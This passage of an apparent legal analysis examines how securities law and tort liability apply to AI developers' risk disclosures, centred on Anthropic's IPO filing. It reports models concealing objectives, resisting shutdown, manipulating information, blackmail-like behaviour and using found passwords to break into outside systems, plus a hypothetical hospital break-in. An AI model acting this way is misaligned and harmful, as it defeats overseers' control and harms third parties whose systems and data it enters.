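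The court also rejected some trial judges' view that a pattern lasting less than two months cannot be a "trend" under Item 303. It noted that a single event or uncertainty can also require disclosure, and that companies must quantify the effects where reasonably practicable. But it ruled that Item 105 did not require Robinhood to break down its second-quarter revenue by source. Judge Rawlinson dissented from most of the decision. She thought Robinhood had not misled anyone, given its disclaimers and what investors already knew.

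The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Robinhood Markets Inc. v. Sodha* (2026) sets out the two questions before the justices. The first is whether a company can violate Section 11's ban on misleading omissions if no court has asked which statement the omission made misleading. The second is whether Item 303 requires companies to disclose and quantify interim results before their quarterly reports are due.

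In its reply brief, Robinhood (2026) argued that the Ninth Circuit had not found any of its statements misleading and had treated materiality as a substitute for that finding. Alston & Bird's *Robinhood Markets Inc. v. Sodha* (2026), written from a defense viewpoint, adds that results for part of a quarter are volatile and that plaintiffs can always find something that looks important in hindsight. Chung's *US Supreme Court to consider lawsuit over Robinhood's 2021 IPO* (2026) reports the investors' answer that the case is about "classic half-truths". The Trump administration supports Robinhood, and Chung expects a ruling by the end of June.

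Robinhood's textual argument seems strong, because Section 11 refers to facts "necessary to make the statements therein not misleading", and a company can omit an important fact without making any of its statements misleading. The investors could still win under a narrower rule, since Robinhood chose to publish only some of its second-quarter figures.

The Robinhood case is about financial results, but its reasoning could extend to safety. Suppose an AI developer's registration statement reports 20 serious agent incidents up to June, and 60 more occur before it sells shares in September. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, the developer would have to disclose the later incidents if they were material. If Robinhood wins, investors would also have to show that omitting them made the June figure, or another statement, misleading. Investors could probably show that in this example, but a developer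 that had published no figure would be better protected.

In another petition, a software company and its underwriters ask the Court whether describing "unmaterialized risks as hypothetical" violates Section 11 (Mealey's, *High Court Asked To Clarify When IPO Risk Disclosures Become Misleading*, 2026).

### Telling regulators one thing and investors another

The reports that state AI laws require expose companies to what Pao and colleagues call "dual misrepresentation risk". A developer that plays down a danger in its report to New York may violate the RAISE Act, which prohibits materially false or misleading reports. If it reports the danger accurately but tells investors that everything is under control, the investors may sue for fraud and use the report as evidence.

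What a company publishes about its AI and what it tells investors can conflict even if nobody intends to deceive anyone. Pao and colleagues give the example of a company whose transparency report describes an incident-reporting system for one family of models, but whose chief executive then tells investors that the system covers all the AI products customers build on those models. They advise companies to watch for words such as "all", "every" and "fully", which turn a general assurance into a claim that someone can check. Statements about training data could conflict in the same way. A California law requires developers to post information about the data they used, including whether it contained copyrighted material, and investors could compare this with claims about licensing.

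The argument is persuasive about evidence, but a difference between two documents does not prove that either is false. A state report may cover a danger that is too small to matter to investors, while a securities filing may cover lawsuits and lost customers that the AI statutes do not address. The usual halt on discovery would also keep most confidential reports out of investors' complaints. Such suits are few so far. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up 7 percent from 2024, and that total is not limited to cases about safety.

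A company may also have to tell investors about a risk that is already public elsewhere. In the Cardone case, the SEC's letter objecting to the projections was public. A&O Shearman's *Ninth Circuit Reinstates Putative Class Action Against Real Estate Syndicator* reports that the court still treated the failure to tell investors about the letter as a potentially actionable omission. An AI developer might face the same objection if it described a serious failure in a system card but left it out of its registration statement. It would have a better defense in a fraud suit over widely traded shares, where courts often assume that the price already reflects public information.

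Pao and colleagues recommend that companies have their compliance, securities and communications staff review AI statements together and use the same terms in every document. They also suggest plain, nontechnical language in public statements, to avoid the trouble Cruise had with "Level 4". Plain language would reduce the company's legal risk, but investors might learn less from it than from a precise figure.

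## What have AI companies told investors about catastrophic risk?

Until 2026, technology companies mostly described AI to investors as a risk to the companies' own reputations. Microsoft's annual report for 2018 warned that problems with AI in its products "may result in reputational harm or liability". Alphabet, Google's parent, wrote in its report for the same year that AI products could raise ethical and legal challenges that "may negatively affect our brands". Both warnings were reasonable, but neither mentioned that some AI researchers feared AI could cause mass deaths.

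The SEC's rules partly explain this style. Item 105 of Regulation S-K asks a company to explain how each risk affects the company or its shares, so companies describe a danger to other people as a cost to the business. A company whose product might kill someone can describe the lawsuits, lost customers and new regulations that could follow, and mention the death only as their cause.

Companies now mention AI risks to investors far more often than they did a few years ago. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports that over 7,000 companies had filed in five years. The share mentioning an AI risk rose from 4 percent in 2020 to more than 43 percent in 2024. Legal and competitive risks were the most common, and many companies wrote in general terms or gave little detail about their efforts to reduce the risk. In 2025 the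 Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72 percent of the large companies in the S&P 500 index disclosed a material AI risk, up from 12 percent in 2023. The most common concern was still reputation, which 38 percent mentioned.

These figures count mentions, so they are weak evidence of how much danger the companies saw. More companies were using AI each year, and lawyers tend to copy risk factors from one another, either of which could raise the count.

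### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic announced on June 1, 2026 that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement. In September, Reuters saw an early version with 80 pages of risks, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026). *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in the public filing of October 26.

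In the SEC filing quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic wrote that people "both within our organization" and outside it had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. It said the risk would be greatest if someone misused or weaponized such systems, or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy.

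Anthropic's lawyers seem to have chosen these words carefully. The company reports that people have concerns, which is true, but does not say whether it shares them. It attributes the danger to advanced AI in general, not to its Claude models, and says the danger arises if safeguards are inadequate. Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that attempts to get around them have already succeeded. A plaintiff could cite both passages to argue that Anthropic has admitted the necessary precautions are not fully in place.

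Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI companies closely, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks Anthropic wanted to sound as normal as possible and played down the danger "quite a lot". The sentence about existential risk does leave out who was worried. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*.

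Other passages are more specific and will probably matter more in court. Nolan reports that Anthropic said in the filing that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behavior. The company expects this may make it harder to measure alignment, meaning how closely a model's behavior matches what its developers intended. Anthropic also relies on Claude for a growing share of its code and research, including safety research. If Claude misbehaved in that work, it could introduce flaws into later models, and the company would be relying partly on Claude to find them.

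Anthropic has told investors that some of the behavior it warns about has already occurred. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) quotes a passage saying that the company's models had tried in testing to "resist shutdown, conceal or manipulate information" and had shown behavior resembling blackmail. The company also told investors that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people developing chemical or biological weapons.

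Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In one case, a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and looked at an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

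Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover the losses from a catastrophic AI incident. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that the company doubted insurers' expertise as well as their capacity. Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit.

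### How SpaceX and OpenAI compare

SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic in AI, devoted 38 of the more than 250 pages in its share registration to risk factors, by Ortutay's count. That is at most 15 percent, compared with 28 percent for Anthropic. Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, according to a chart accompanying Mills's article, compared with 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, and 15,600 for Meta.

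The length of a company's risk section is a poor measure of its candor. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic's pages also cover data centers, dependence on a few large customers and a dispute with the Pentagon, and Mowshowitz found a lot of repetition in them. The sentence about existential risk is 61 words long.

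The content of the filings is a better basis for comparison. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in a share offering. If Mills is right, SpaceX did not go as far, although it develops the same kind of technology. Investors could not conclude from this that SpaceX's models are safer, because the company might have tested less, found less, or decided that a danger common to the whole industry did not belong in its filing. Item 105 could allow that last decision because it covers only material risks, and lawyers can disagree about whether the risk of human extinction is material.

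CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI also filed confidentially for a share offering in June. No public version of the filing appears to be available yet. OpenAI's lawyers can now read Anthropic's risk factors before they finish their own, and investors will probably compare the two. OpenAI would need a good explanation if it left out a warning that its main competitor had given, particularly after the attack on Hugging Face.

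### Why there is no precedent

No court appears to have ruled on a warning like Anthropic's, and the company's shares began trading only on November 19, 2026.

The SEC let the registration statement take effect without ruling on whether it was adequate. Its staff review whether a filing follows the disclosure rules, not whether the shares are a safe investment, and investors can still sue over a filing the staff have reviewed. Direct Message News reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to Amodei asking for "greater scrutiny" before the risks became intertwined with public markets.

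If AI caused human extinction, no one could sue the company afterward, so the threat of such a lawsuit gives it no reason to describe that risk accurately. A court could still rule on the company's statements before any catastrophe if new information about the risk caused its shares to fall. For example, executives might publicly estimate a 5 percent chance of catastrophe while privately believing it was 40 percent. If a leaked memo revealed this and the shares lost a third of their value, investors would have a loss and a statement to challenge.

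Time limits are another obstacle. Investors must bring a Section 11 claim within three years of the offering, even if they discover the problem later, and a fraud claim within five years of the violation. Someone who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 could not use Section 11 to sue over a disaster in 2030, even if the registration statement had omitted the risk.

### Nuclear plants, drugs and climate change

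Nuclear power is probably the closest comparison for disasters after which courts would still function. American utilities have told investors for years that a major accident could cause deaths and create liabilities beyond their insurance and other resources, so that part of Anthropic's warning is not new. But Congress limited the utilities' financial risk in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each nuclear site carries private insurance, all the operators contribute if damages from an accident exceed that insurance, and the law caps their total liability at about $16 billion. Investors can therefore estimate the most a utility would have to pay. They can't do the same for Anthropic because no such law covers AI developers.

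In 2008, engineers working for Tokyo Electric Power calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 meters could strike its Fukushima nuclear plant. The company had not built defenses against a wave that high before a tsunami flooded the plant in 2011. Shareholders sued former executives on the company's behalf, and in 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, then nearly $100 billion. An appeals court overturned the judgment in 2025 because it did not think the forecast had been reliable enough to require the executives to shut down the plant. The case was about their duty to prevent the accident, not about disclosure, but a dispute over AI could raise the same issue, because an AI developer would also argue that its early warnings were too uncertain to act on.

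Drug makers have better data on harm than AI developers do, because clinical trials compare patients who take a drug with patients who do not. This gives investors and doctors a rate of harm to examine. In 2000, a trial of Merck's painkiller Vioxx found more heart attacks among patients taking it than among those taking naproxen, an older drug. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the second group. It withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after another trial found a higher risk than with a placebo. Merck later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle injury claims and, in 2016, more than $800 million to settle with investors, who said it had not believed its own explanation. The same trial results were important in both sets of cases, and an AI developer's safety tests could be important in the same way. But nobody can run a controlled trial of a catastrophe, so the comparison works best for harms that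 occur often enough to count.

Investors can't escape the dangers of climate change or AI by moving their money from one company to another. In 2019, ExxonMobil won a case in which the New York attorney general accused it of misleading investors about how it accounted for the cost of future climate regulation. The state argued that Exxon told investors it used one set of estimated costs while its staff used lower ones in planning. Justice Barry Ostrager found no proof that this would have misled a reasonable investor. He stressed that he was deciding a securities case, not a climate case, and was not excusing Exxon from responsibility for its emissions.

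A judge in an AI securities case would probably take the same approach, asking whether the company described its own tests, costs and plans accurately and avoiding a ruling on whether the technology could end humanity.

### One warning, two kinds of lawsuit

Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). The company is probably right, though the same statements will also protect it.

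Suppose that in 2027 a hotel chain uses a Claude agent to organize its bookings. The agent finds a password, enters a nearby hospital's computer system and exposes patients' records. Anthropic's shares fall. An investor would struggle to prove that the company hid the danger, because Anthropic described a very similar incident in its registration statement. The investor would need to show that the description was incomplete.

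The patients would be in a stronger position, because they could use the same passage to show that Anthropic knew by October 26, 2026 that its models could use a password they had found to enter someone else's system. The hearsay rule should not keep the passage out, since it is the company's own statement. Anthropic could answer that the earlier break-ins happened in cybersecurity evaluations, where models had tasks that involved hacking, and that managing hotel bookings is different. It could also point to safeguards it had added since. These are reasonable arguments about what precautions it should have taken, but Anthropic could hardly say that nobody had foreseen the danger.

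The Securities Act requires a company's chief executive, finance chief and most of its board to sign its registration statement. In California, those signatures would help a plaintiff seeking punitive damages connect the company's knowledge to someone senior, as the law requires. The plaintiff would still have to prove conscious disregard, and a company that works hard to reduce a known risk has not disregarded it.

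Both sides of that argument could cite the filing. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company says it will lose to competitors if it fails. Ortutay quotes Anthropic's warning that such progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". A plaintiff could argue that Anthropic knew it might lose control and continued for commercial reasons. Anthropic could cite its statement, which EconoTimes describes, that it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if a model needs more testing, even if doing so weakens its competitive position. The strength of each argument would depend on whether Anthropic had actually delayed any release.

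The passages differ in how much they help each side:

| What Anthropic told investors | Protection against investors' claims | Value to an injured plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| People inside and outside the company fear catastrophic or existential harm | Strong against a claim that it hid the general danger | Low, because it identifies no particular product or failure |
| Its models have become better at concealing their objectives | Good, unless the company knew the problem was much worse than it suggested | Moderate; it suggests that passing a safety test was not enough |
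| Its most capable models could help people develop weapons | Good | High if someone uses one of those models in an attack |
| Four models broke into real systems during evaluations | Strong for those incidents, weaker if it left out similar ones | High if an agent does something similar |

These passages don't warn the people who use Claude, since few of them will read 335 pages of securities disclosure before using it. A large business customer's lawyers may well have read the filing, so Anthropic could argue that such a customer knew the risk. That argument would not help Anthropic against the hospital's patients, who had never used Claude and could not have protected themselves even if they had read the filing.

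Chakravorti, a business-school dean at Tufts University, also complains that the filing covers the harm AI could do to Anthropic's shareholders but not to everyone else. For example, it mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of professional skills. He wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement". Securities law does not require one, and a prospectus may be the wrong place for that information. But a document written for the public could serve as a warning in a way that a prospectus cannot, if users saw it.

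### When a general warning is not enough

A general warning can mislead investors if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility, as the rulings on Alphabet and Facebook show. Anthropic avoided the most obvious version of this mistake by writing that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

An investor could still object that this leaves out how often outsiders bypassed the safeguards. If they had done so a dozen times, mostly with trivial results, the phrase would probably be enough. But if they had done so thousands of times and obtained instructions for making weapons, a reasonable investor might feel misled.

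Disclosing only some incidents can be riskier than disclosing none. Anthropic said that four models had entered outside systems, and investors could reasonably take that figure as complete for that kind of event. If the company's logs showed six more break-ins of similar severity before the offering, the figure would be a half-truth. If the company didn't know about all six, its ignorance could defeat a fraud claim but not a Section 11 claim, so it matters whether it wrote "four models did this" or "we have identified four".

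The same distinction applies to Anthropic's assurance that it found "no evidence" of models pursuing goals of their own. Taken literally, this describes the result of a search. It could mislead investors if the search was superficial, because under *Omnicare* a company's opinion can imply that it made a reasonable inquiry. The assurance would be easy to defend if Anthropic's investigators had read all of the models' records from the evaluations, but much harder if they had read only a small sample without telling investors.

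A company can leave minor incidents out of its disclosures to investors. One false tip to the police, like the one that Philadelphia officials say an Anthropic model submitted in July 2026, would probably not affect the value of the company's shares. A hundred false tips to different police forces might, because they would suggest a fault in the product.

Staff opinions are harder to assess. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated the risk that AI kills all humans within the decade at above 10 percent. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, also quotes him as writing that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. That week, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how Anthropic's lawyers would describe such fears in a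 prospectus. The lawyers used the word "concerns" and gave no number.

An investor could argue that the word suggests only a few employees were worried, when those worried included the chief executive and a senior safety researcher. But both had stated their estimates publicly, so Anthropic would probably win an argument over the percentages. The lack of a plan is a better basis for a claim because it concerns the company's work, though Hubinger had disclosed that publicly too. The investor's case would be strongest if the company had reached a similar conclusion in an internal review and kept it private.

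Executives can also create problems by being more reassuring outside the filing than in it. According to Direct Message News, Amodei said at the opening bell on November 19 that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. Mills reports that the company had warned in its registration statement that models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic slows down whenever that happens. If it later released a model that its own safety staff said they had not had time to test, investors could compare its conduct with Amodei's promise, although a court might regard the promise as too vague to rely on.

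Now that Anthropic is public, it must also disclose certain important events between annual reports on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. One item on the form covers material cybersecurity incidents, but the SEC defines these as threats to the company's own systems or the information in them. If a Claude agent broke into the hospital in the earlier example without putting Anthropic's data at risk, that item would not require a report. No other item specifically covers harm caused by a company's AI, so unless another disclosure rule applied, investors might first learn of the break-in from the hospital.

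## Can shareholders recover losses when a hidden risk comes to light?

Shareholders do not necessarily have a claim when a serious AI incident becomes public and the developer's shares fall by a fifth. Under Rule 10b-5, the basis of most such suits, they must show that the company misled them intentionally or recklessly and that the deception caused their loss. Section 11 claims are easier to prove but cover only registration statements.

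| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading statement | Investors must prove one, in any public or private communication | Investors must prove one in the registration statement, or a missing fact that SEC rules required |
| Scienter | Investors must prove it | Not required |
| Reliance | Required, though courts often presume it | Usually not required |
| Loss causation | Investors must prove it | The defendant can reduce damages by proving that something else caused the loss |

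### The four elements

The first element, a misleading statement, depends on the rules about half-truths. For scienter, the Supreme Court held in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) that judges must compare the inference of fraud with innocent explanations. Suppose an executive praises a model's safeguards a week after staff recorded repeated failures. The executive may have lied, or may never have heard about the failures. If the two explanations are equally convincing, the suit can continue.

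Investors would find it hard to prove individually that they relied on a company's statement, since few people read securities filings. *Basic v. Levinson* therefore lets courts presume that anyone who buys widely traded shares relies on the market price, which reflects the company's public statements. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that its statement did not affect the price. Goldman Sachs did this after investors challenged statements such as "our clients' interests always come first". In 2023 the Second Circuit ruled that the investors could not sue as a class, because the statements were so much more general than the conflicts of interest that later came out. An AI developer that had told investors only that it took safety seriously could make a similar argument.

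To recover losses, shareholders have to prove loss causation, which means showing that the share price fell because the truth behind the deception emerged. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), investors said the company had exaggerated the prospects of a device for asthma patients. The Supreme Court held that paying an inflated price is not itself a loss, because the buyer could resell at that price before anyone learns the truth.

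Section 11 reverses this burden. If someone buys shares at $100 in a public offering and sues when they are worth $70, damages start at $30 a share. The company must then prove how much of the fall had another cause, such as a drop in all technology shares.

### How internal tests support scienter

A statement can be hard to explain as an innocent mistake if the speaker had already seen an internal test result that contradicted it. CRA's *AI-related securities litigation* (2026) describes a suit against Evolv, which makes AI weapons scanners. Investors alleged that the public version of a third-party report on the scanners differed from the version Evolv received privately, and that Evolv had helped shape the public version without saying so. If the private version was less favorable and executives had read it, they could not easily claim an honest mistake.

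Investors rarely have such documents when they sue, because discovery has not begun. Many rely on accounts from current or former employees, and judges want those accounts to be detailed. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) contrasts two rulings. A New York judge let investors challenge GigaCloud's claim to use "complex AI software", largely because IT and supply-chain staff had described the manual work behind it. A California judge gave no weight to a witness who said Tesla's Autopilot department "absolutely" knew that Elon Musk was exaggerating, because the account was too vague.

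A former AI safety researcher who said that everyone knew a model was dangerous would probably have the same problem as the Tesla witness. It would help investors much more if the researcher could say that they sent the chief executive a report on May 3 showing 40 escapes in 500 tests.

Investors could also hire an expert to test the model, but most trial judges do not credit expert opinions in a complaint unless particular facts support them, according to Skadden's *AI-Related Claims and Other Securities Litigation Trends to Watch*. Even a well-documented outside test shows only how the model behaves, not what executives knew when they spoke.

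### Why an accident does not prove fraud

In July 2024 a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Its shares fell sharply, and investors sued. According to A&O Shearman's *Western District Of Texas Dismisses Putative Securities Class Action Against Cybersecurity Company*, a Texas judge dismissed the suit in January 2026, though the investors could try again. The judge found that they had adequately challenged only two statements and had not raised a strong inference of scienter. The crash was good evidence that the update was faulty, but executives could have sincerely believed what they said about the company's technology.

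A general warning may also protect a company that already has the problem it warns about. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2026 Midyear Assessment* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Second Circuit rejected a suit against Gap, which had warned that it might misjudge demand for clothes when it allegedly already had. The court reasoned that every clothing retailer has this problem, so the warning did not imply that Gap had avoided it. The court distinguished such risks from "discrete, context-dependent, or event-driven" ones. An AI developer could argue that investors know some users will get past its safeguards, but a break-in at a hospital looks more like a discrete event.

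Investors have a stronger case after an accident when the company has made specific claims about safety. Massey Energy, a coal company, had told investors that its injury rate was low and improving. In April 2010 an explosion at one of its West Virginia mines killed 29 people. Investors alleged that the injury figures were false and pointed to the company's long record of safety violations. A judge let the case proceed in 2012, and it later settled for $265 million.

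Even investors who prove that a company lied about safety may not recover their whole loss. Suppose a developer's shares trade at $200 because it has said a serious accident is practically impossible. Its own tests suggest a 5 percent chance of such an accident in the next year, which would halve the share price. If investors had known this, they might have paid about $195. The accident then happens, and the shares fall by $100. The company would say that its lie cost investors $5 a share and that the other $95 was bad luck. Investors would claim the full $100, arguing that they would never have bought the shares if they had known the truth.

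BP's shareholders made a version of the investors' argument after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. In *Ludlow v. BP* (2015), the Fifth Circuit refused to let people who had bought shares before the spill sue as a class on this theory, because some of them might have bought even if they had known the risk was higher. It allowed a class of people who bought after the spill began, when BP was allegedly understating how much oil was escaping. BP settled with them for $175 million.

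After a panel blew off a 737 Max in flight in January 2024, investors sued Boeing over its assurances about safety. In July 2026, the Fourth Circuit reversed an order letting them sue as a class, because their expert had not explained how to calculate how much Boeing's share price was inflated on any given day, Cornerstone Research reports.

### Vioxx

Injury and investor claims over Merck's painkiller Vioxx both relied on what the company learned from its trials. US regulators approved the drug in May 1999, and in March 2000 Merck received the results of a trial comparing Vioxx with naproxen in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. In figures published that November, 0.4 percent of patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of those taking naproxen.

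On March 9, 2000, Edward Scolnick, Merck's head of research, wrote in an email that the cardiovascular events "are clearly there" and called them "mechanism based", which suggests he thought Vioxx was causing them. Merck announced the trial results later that month and suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. Because Merck had disclosed the results, investors had to show that it did not believe its own explanation for them.

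The explanation had some basis, because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. But in September 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned Merck that its promotion of Vioxx played down the heart findings and that the naproxen theory was unproven.

The later trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, which could not have protected anyone's heart, and found about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events among people taking Vioxx. When Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004, its shares fell 27 percent, from $45.07 to $33, cutting its market value by about $27 billion. On November 1, The Wall Street Journal reported on internal emails, including Scolnick's, and the shares fell almost another 10 percent.

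The two price falls raise different questions about loss causation. Merck could argue that the first reflected the loss of a profitable drug, which would have hurt shareholders even if the company had been honest from the start. Investors could answer that the withdrawal disproved the naproxen explanation, which had kept the price up. The second fall fits a fraud claim better because it followed news about what Merck knew, though traders may also have feared that Merck would have to pay patients more.

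In November 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of about 27,000 injury suits by patients, although it had won most of the cases that went to trial. Patients could argue that Merck should have warned them in 2000, even if it sincerely believed the naproxen theory. But they had to show that Vioxx had caused their own heart attacks, and many people have heart attacks without taking it.

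Investors didn't have to prove that Vioxx had injured any particular patient, but they did have to prove scienter, which generally means intent to deceive. That requirement also kept their case from being dismissed as too late. They had first sued in November 2003, and Merck said they had missed a two-year deadline because the FDA's warning and other bad news had been public since 2001. In *Merck v. Reynolds* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the two years begin only when a reasonably diligent investor would have discovered the facts of the violation, including scienter, because evidence that a statement was wrong does not necessarily show that the speaker was lying.

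Merck settled with investors in January 2016, more than 12 years after the first complaint, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $830 million plus up to $232 million for legal fees and expenses. The $830 million was about 3 percent of the value its shares lost on the day of the withdrawal.

An AI developer could end up in a similar position without hiding any data. For example, it might publish test results showing that its model tried to avoid shutdown, but say the test's artificial setting caused the behavior, even though its head of research privately thought the model itself was the cause.

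### People v. Exxon Mobil

Internal figures that differ from public ones do not always prove deception, as New York's suit over Exxon's climate-cost estimates shows. Exxon told investors that the cost would reach as much as $80 per ton of carbon emissions by 2040, but it used lower costs in its internal planning. The state sued over the difference in October 2018 and estimated that shareholders had lost between $476 million and $1.6 billion.

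The state lost despite having several advantages over a private investor. It had investigated for about three years and could use Exxon's internal documents. It also sued under New York's Martin Act, which does not require the attorney general to prove scienter or reliance.

After a 12-day trial, Justice Barry Ostrager ruled in December 2019 that the two sets of figures had different purposes. Exxon used the higher ones to estimate how climate policy would affect global demand for oil and gas, and the lower ones to estimate what particular projects would pay for their emissions. No investor testified to having been misled, and Ostrager did not find the state's experts persuasive. (In May 2026 a Texas jury also cleared Exxon in a separate suit over statements about the profitability of some of its operations.)

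An AI developer could use the same defense. Suppose it tells investors that its model gives dangerous answers in 2 percent of tests, but the rate in an internal report is 12 percent. The developer has a good defense if the 12 percent comes from tests with the safeguards switched off, but a much weaker one if both figures describe the product that customers use.

### Suing directors for ignoring warning signs

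Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf, which is called a derivative suit. Any damages go to the company rather than to the shareholders. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where *In re Caremark* (1996) established that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. Directors can be liable if they set up no system for learning about serious problems, or if they consciously ignore the problems it reveals. Carelessness alone does not make them liable, and few of these suits succeed.

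*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. In 2015 an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, killed three people who had eaten Blue Bell ice cream. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its staff. Managers had received positive tests for listeria in earlier years, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that only made ice cream.

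Boeing's directors faced a similar suit after 737 Max crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In 2021 a Delaware judge found it reasonable to infer that the board had no real system for monitoring aircraft safety and had treated the first crash mainly as a public-relations problem. The directors settled that November for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The company also agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience.

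Directors who never heard about a danger can use that as a defense in a fraud suit, but in these cases their ignorance may show that they failed to set up a reporting system. Delaware law also lets shareholders request certain company records to look for evidence before they sue. Boeing's shareholders obtained more than 44,000 documents this way. In 2025, Delaware limited this right mainly to formal records such as board minutes and materials. Those may be enough evidence if the minutes of an AI developer's board never mention safety tests.

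Delaware judges are less willing to hold directors liable for ordinary business risks than for allowing the company to break the law. In 2022 one judge dismissed a suit over the hacking of the software company SolarWinds, partly because the shareholders had not alleged that the directors let it violate any law. The new state AI laws could give shareholders a violation to allege. If a developer violated California's SB 53 by ignoring its own safety framework, and its directors had never asked about the framework, its shareholders would have a better argument than the SolarWinds shareholders had. No court appears to have ruled on such a claim.

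A suit against Alphabet's directors also depends on alleged lawbreaking. Its central claim is that the directors ignored warning signs that Alphabet was unlawfully training AI on creative works, images and voiceprints, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*.

### What changes for a public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and OpenAI's business has been one since October 2025. Delaware requires directors of such companies to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. If Anthropic's directors delayed a profitable model because of a worrying test result, shareholders would find it hard to sue over the lost revenue. The law protects such a decision if the directors were informed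 and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it.

Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to balance these interests, but only if together they own at least 2 percent of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 percent. Members of the public cannot sue on this ground, even if the company's AI has injured them. OpenAI's directors have a stricter obligation under a 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general, which requires them to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters.

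A public purpose doesn't excuse directors from overseeing the company or change what it must tell investors. It may give investors more statements to challenge, because Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years.

### Securities suits over AI so far

Cornerstone Research counted 7 AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. Law360's *Midyear Trends, Takeaways as Securities Class Actions Surge* (2026) cites a count of 18 for the same half-year from NERA, another consulting firm. According to the article, the increase may partly reflect the growing number of companies that talk to investors about AI.

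In most of these suits, investors allege that a company exaggerated what its AI could do or how much money it would make. CRA examined 87 suits filed from 2021 to early 2026 and found that 67 included claims about demand or revenue and 37 included claims about exaggerated capabilities, with many suits making several kinds of claim. For example, Apple's investors allege that the company promoted an AI version of its assistant Siri without a working model. As of May 2026, they were waiting for a ruling on Apple's motion to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm* (2026).

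CRA also found 25 suits about concealed limits or failures and 24 about risk disclosures. Eight were in both groups, so 41 of the 87 suits involved something like a hidden risk, though the risk was usually commercial. Reddit's investors, for instance, said the company had played down the traffic it was losing to Google's AI-generated search results.

Only a few suits allege a danger to people. The suits against Tesla and Cruise concerned self-driving cars, and the one against Evolv concerned scanners that allegedly missed some weapons. CVS's investors said the company had secretly used AI to deny elderly patients care they needed.

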